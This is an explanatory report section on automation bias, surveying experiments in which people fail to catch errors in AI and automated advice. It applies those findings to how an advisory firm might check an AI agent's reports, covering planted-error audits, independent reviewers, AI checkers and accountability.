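Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when other information contradicts it. Much of the early research concerned aircraft cockpits. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of mistake this bias causes. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a reviewer never looks for a cancellation letter because the report doesn't mention one. They make a commission error when they follow a machine's wrong instruction, as when a reviewer accepts the label "recurring" for the licence payment.

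Skitka had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students with it missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

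Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for the others. An AI agent could likewise improve a firm's average report while making its staff worse at catching the occasional serious errors that lead to claims.

### Better AI and less attentive people

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people have less reason to stay attentive as AI gets better, so a very good system can lead to worse joint decisions than a mediocre one. He tested this by having 181 professional recruiters each review 44 résumés and judge the applicants' mathematical ability, using data from an international test of adult skills. Big Think reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did worse than recruiters with the poorer AI.

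In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) questions the popular interpretation of this experiment. If the AI is usually right, a recruiter who follows it may do better than one who often overrules it. The result is a warning about reviewers' attention, but it doesn't show that a firm should buy a worse agent.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment on work much closer to the acquisition report. It involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it finished about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better answers. In another task, consultants had to decide which of a company's brands deserved investment. They needed to read a spreadsheet together with interview notes to get the right answer, and the researchers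 had chosen the task because the model was likely to get it wrong. About 84% of consultants without AI answered correctly, compared with 60% to 70% of those who had it.

Current models would probably do much better on that task. The finding about the consultants is less likely to be out of date, since many of them accepted the model's answer even though they had the notes that contradicted it.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

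Doctors can miss errors in AI advice even after training in how to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show how they would have done without it.

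Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but even senior reviewers miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A partner reviewing an agent's work is in a similar position after reading ten good reports from it.

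For data analysis, the reviewer's own skills matter a great deal. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), marketing and sales professionals could not reliably verify AI analyses of marketing data, even though they had plain-language explanations, were repeatedly warned that the AI often made mistakes, and were explicitly asked to find them. Breaking each analysis into steps and showing alternatives helped somewhat, but people often struggled to reason through them. A junior employee who has never built a revenue table may have the same trouble checking one.

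*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested how well people used an AI's answers to questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. The AI alone answered 60% correctly. The most helpful form of support was an explanation written by a language model. With it, people agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers but corrected only 47.5% of its wrong ones. With the other forms of support, they did no better than the AI alone.

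Reviewers can also add errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI system's advice in 30.5% of trials. The advice had been correct in about two-thirds of those trials, so the overrides introduced more than twice as many errors as they removed. Changing how the system presented its advice affected how often participants accepted it, but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

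The problem may be smaller in professional firms than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers who had little reason to take care, while the four that found none all used experts on work that suited them. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes.

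Professionals doing familiar work probably check better than online workers, but the radiologists were specialists too. Surveys don't resolve how well professionals check. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 75% of people who answered a question about checking AI output said they did so at least sometimes, but their answers don't show how many mistakes they found.

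### A company that doubled its output

Checking also becomes harder to sustain when AI produces more work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each developer completed. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The company roughly reached the goal in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI-written work.

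By then, the number of pull requests had roughly tripled, while the number of human reviewers had grown by only half. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Much of the remaining human review also became less detailed, with people leaving written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. About half still received a human approval with no comment.

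The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, though it should have risen if the lost review had been catching many serious mistakes. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. The changes labelled as AI-written may also have been safer to begin with.

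One explanation is that much of the human review had added little, and another is that AI reviewers and automated tests took over the useful part. Either would be encouraging for software companies, but an advisory firm can't assume that either applies to its reports. A developer can run a program, see a test fail and often undo a bad change within minutes. An error in a revenue table doesn't cause a visible failure, and a client who relies on it to buy a company can't easily undo the purchase.

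Firms can make some research more like code by adding their own tests. For example, the advisory firm could require the classified revenue to add up to the total in the audited accounts, and every "recurring" customer to have paid in at least two years. In the acquisition, the total would have been right, but the licence customer would have failed the payment test. No such test exists for whether customers will stay after the sale.

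### Better ways to check

Telling people to be careful does little to reduce errors. In a second experiment with the flight simulator, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Students made no fewer errors when they worked with a second person, were told they must verify the aid, or saw the word "verify" beside each message. Those taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events.

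Reviewers do better when they look at the evidence behind an answer. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose five of ten job applicants using an AI dashboard that had overrated two applicants and underrated one. People who opened more of the detailed pages made better choices, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.49. Careful people may both open more pages and choose better for other reasons, but the mistakes could be found only on those pages. In the acquisition, a reviewer would check each large entry against its contract, though this wouldn't reveal a cancellation letter that the agent left out.

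The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when each correction took extra work. An advisory firm should therefore make questioning an entry at least as easy as approving it. If reviewers must write a memo to reject a figure but can accept it with one click, they are likely to let more of the agent's mistakes through.

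The value of a random sample depends on how well people check it. The earlier sample of 30 contracts had about a 62% chance of including at least one of the nine misread ones. If the reviewer recognises only 47.5% of the errors they see, as the people who answered the LSAT questions did, the chance of finding at least one misread contract falls to about 36%. Sampling is more useful after a full review, when a second reviewer can recheck some entries and estimate how many errors the original reviewer missed.

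A firm can directly measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in the drafts they check. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. Suppose an advisory firm plants 20 errors in a month's drafts and its reviewers find 14, or 70%. If they also find seven real errors, the drafts probably contained about ten, so about three remain. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, and real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, such as a deleted warning. The firm also has to keep a list of the planted errors and correct them all before a report goes out.

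Two reviewers work best if they don't see each other's answers. Skitka's pairs sat at the same display with the same aid, which may be why the extra person made no difference. If two reviewers each catch half of the errors independently, together they catch 75%, but only half if they both miss the same ones.

The overlap between two reviewers' findings helps to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors and the other finds ten, of which eight are the same. The second reviewer caught two-thirds of the first reviewer's errors, so ten is probably about two-thirds of the total, which would be 15. Together they have found 14, leaving about one undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same things, for example because neither searches for letters.

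Ideally, one reviewer should classify the revenue without seeing the agent's answer. Writing down a view before seeing it may not be enough. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people recorded a guess, talked to an AI model and moved towards its answer, and there was no evidence that they became more accurate than the model alone. Showing them arguments for both possible answers did not help. Somebody else should therefore compare the reviewer's classification with the agent's. This roughly doubles the cost of the work, so it makes sense for the 20 largest contracts but not for all 300.

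### A second AI as checker

Another AI system can read every page, but it needs testing just as human reviewers do. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several systems. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested a checker on AI research papers. It used 90 planted errors to measure what the checker missed, and had human researchers judge the checker's criticisms of 60 papers. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors.

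| Material and checker | Planted errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology papers, best single system | 71% | Not measured |
| Psychology papers, all systems combined | 93% | Not measured |
| AI research papers, one checker | 60% | 17% of criticisms |
| Legal briefs, GPT-5 working as an agent | 84% | About 59% of alerts |

The last figure follows from the recall and F1 score that Liu and colleagues report. At that rate, a lawyer would investigate about five alerts for every two real errors found. If each alert took ten minutes to investigate, finding one real error would take about 25 minutes. Running the checker also takes computation, since GPT-5 needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt.

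Combining systems helps because each catches some errors that others miss. But the seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, which he had created by deleting information from a paper. The advisory firm could run three AI checkers over its report and still miss the cancelled renewal. An agent and a checker that use the same model may also misread a contract in the same way. Using a different model for the checker reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it.

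AI checkers also make mistakes. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports that legal models sometimes accept a citation to the right case but the wrong page. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes comments from scientists who found a few cases in which an AI reviewer misquoted a paper or overlooked its supplementary material.

A checker seems most useful when it directs a person's attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors, in which half of ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show how much the light contributed.

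A similar approach has worked for business research. Accenture and MIT ran an experiment with 140 of the consultancy's research professionals (Fortune, 2024), using a tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions in AI-written text. MIT Sloan Management Review's *With Generative AI, Overconfidence Is a Vice* reports that the highlighting could increase accuracy without making the work take significantly longer. Accenture was testing its own tool, so a similar result from another firm would be reassuring.

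There is less evidence that merely making people pause to think helps them catch errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several ways of doing this in AI-assisted writing and found that most differences in how often people accepted faulty work were not statistically significant.

### Whether accountability makes people check

Liability could lead people to catch more errors in AI work if they check more carefully when they have more to lose. Experiments have tested milder pressures than a lawsuit, with mixed results.

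Kupfer and colleagues told one group that they were legally responsible for choosing the job applicants and would have to explain their reasoning. The group reported feeling more responsible but did not check more. People who instead heard that similar systems make errors did check more. A firm may therefore get more checking by giving people a short list of the agent's known mistakes than by reminding them that they are responsible.

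In flight simulations with airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. But *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful people may tend to feel accountable.

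Other experiments are more encouraging. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students on identifying enemies in a simulation, with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. The less reliable aid led to more mistakes, except in the accountability group. Paying people for accuracy can also help. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people answered questions with access to AI advice that was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, they were correct about a third as often as people without AI. With a reward, they consulted the AI less, overrode it more and answered more accurately, but they still said they didn't know far less often than people without AI.

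Court filings provide a rougher test of how well people catch AI errors. Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown each year despite sanctions. Sanctions may still have prevented some, since lawyers' use of AI has also grown. People may become less cautious as they use AI. The Australian legal magazine LSJ describes a University of Wollongong study of "verification drift", in which people who are wary at first come to trust an AI tool's polished answers.

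Liability is therefore more likely to reduce errors by changing what the firm does than by making reviewers fear blame. A firm that expects to pay for errors can give reviewers more time, teach them about the agent's known errors and test whether they catch those errors. This still depends on the firm knowing how often its agent is wrong. With the earlier cost figures, a strictly liable firm that believes errors are a quarter as common as they are will choose 10 hours of review when 20 would be cheapest.

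### The moral crumple zone

If the firm doesn't make those changes, the reviewer may become the person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, and so protect the system and the companies behind it.

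One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious mistakes, but because of automation they had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over in a confusing emergency. Blaming only the pilots overlooks the people who designed and managed that arrangement.

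Elish's description fits a junior with six minutes to approve a 200,000 report well, and also one who has enough time but no access to the contracts. Even a reviewer with formal control may have less control than the firm supposes, because automation bias erodes a person's ability to control an AI system meaningfully (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024).

But a named reviewer can have real power. Unlike the pilots, who had a few minutes in a falling aircraft, a partner can usually delay a report, ask for the contracts and refuse to sign. Excusing that partner because the agent made the original mistake would remove responsibility from someone who could easily have prevented the loss. Naming a reviewer can even strengthen their position, since having to answer for a report gives them a good reason to insist on more time. The argument fails if the firm can overrule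 the reviewer or give the job to someone more compliant.

The firm's records can help show which description fits. Suppose 4% of the agent's drafts contain a serious error, as in the earlier figures, and a reviewer has approved 200 in a row without a change. About eight of those drafts should have contained a serious error, and the chance that none did is roughly 1 in 3,500. The firm could then plant errors to find out whether the reviewer is missing mistakes or reporting them to managers who send the work out anyway.
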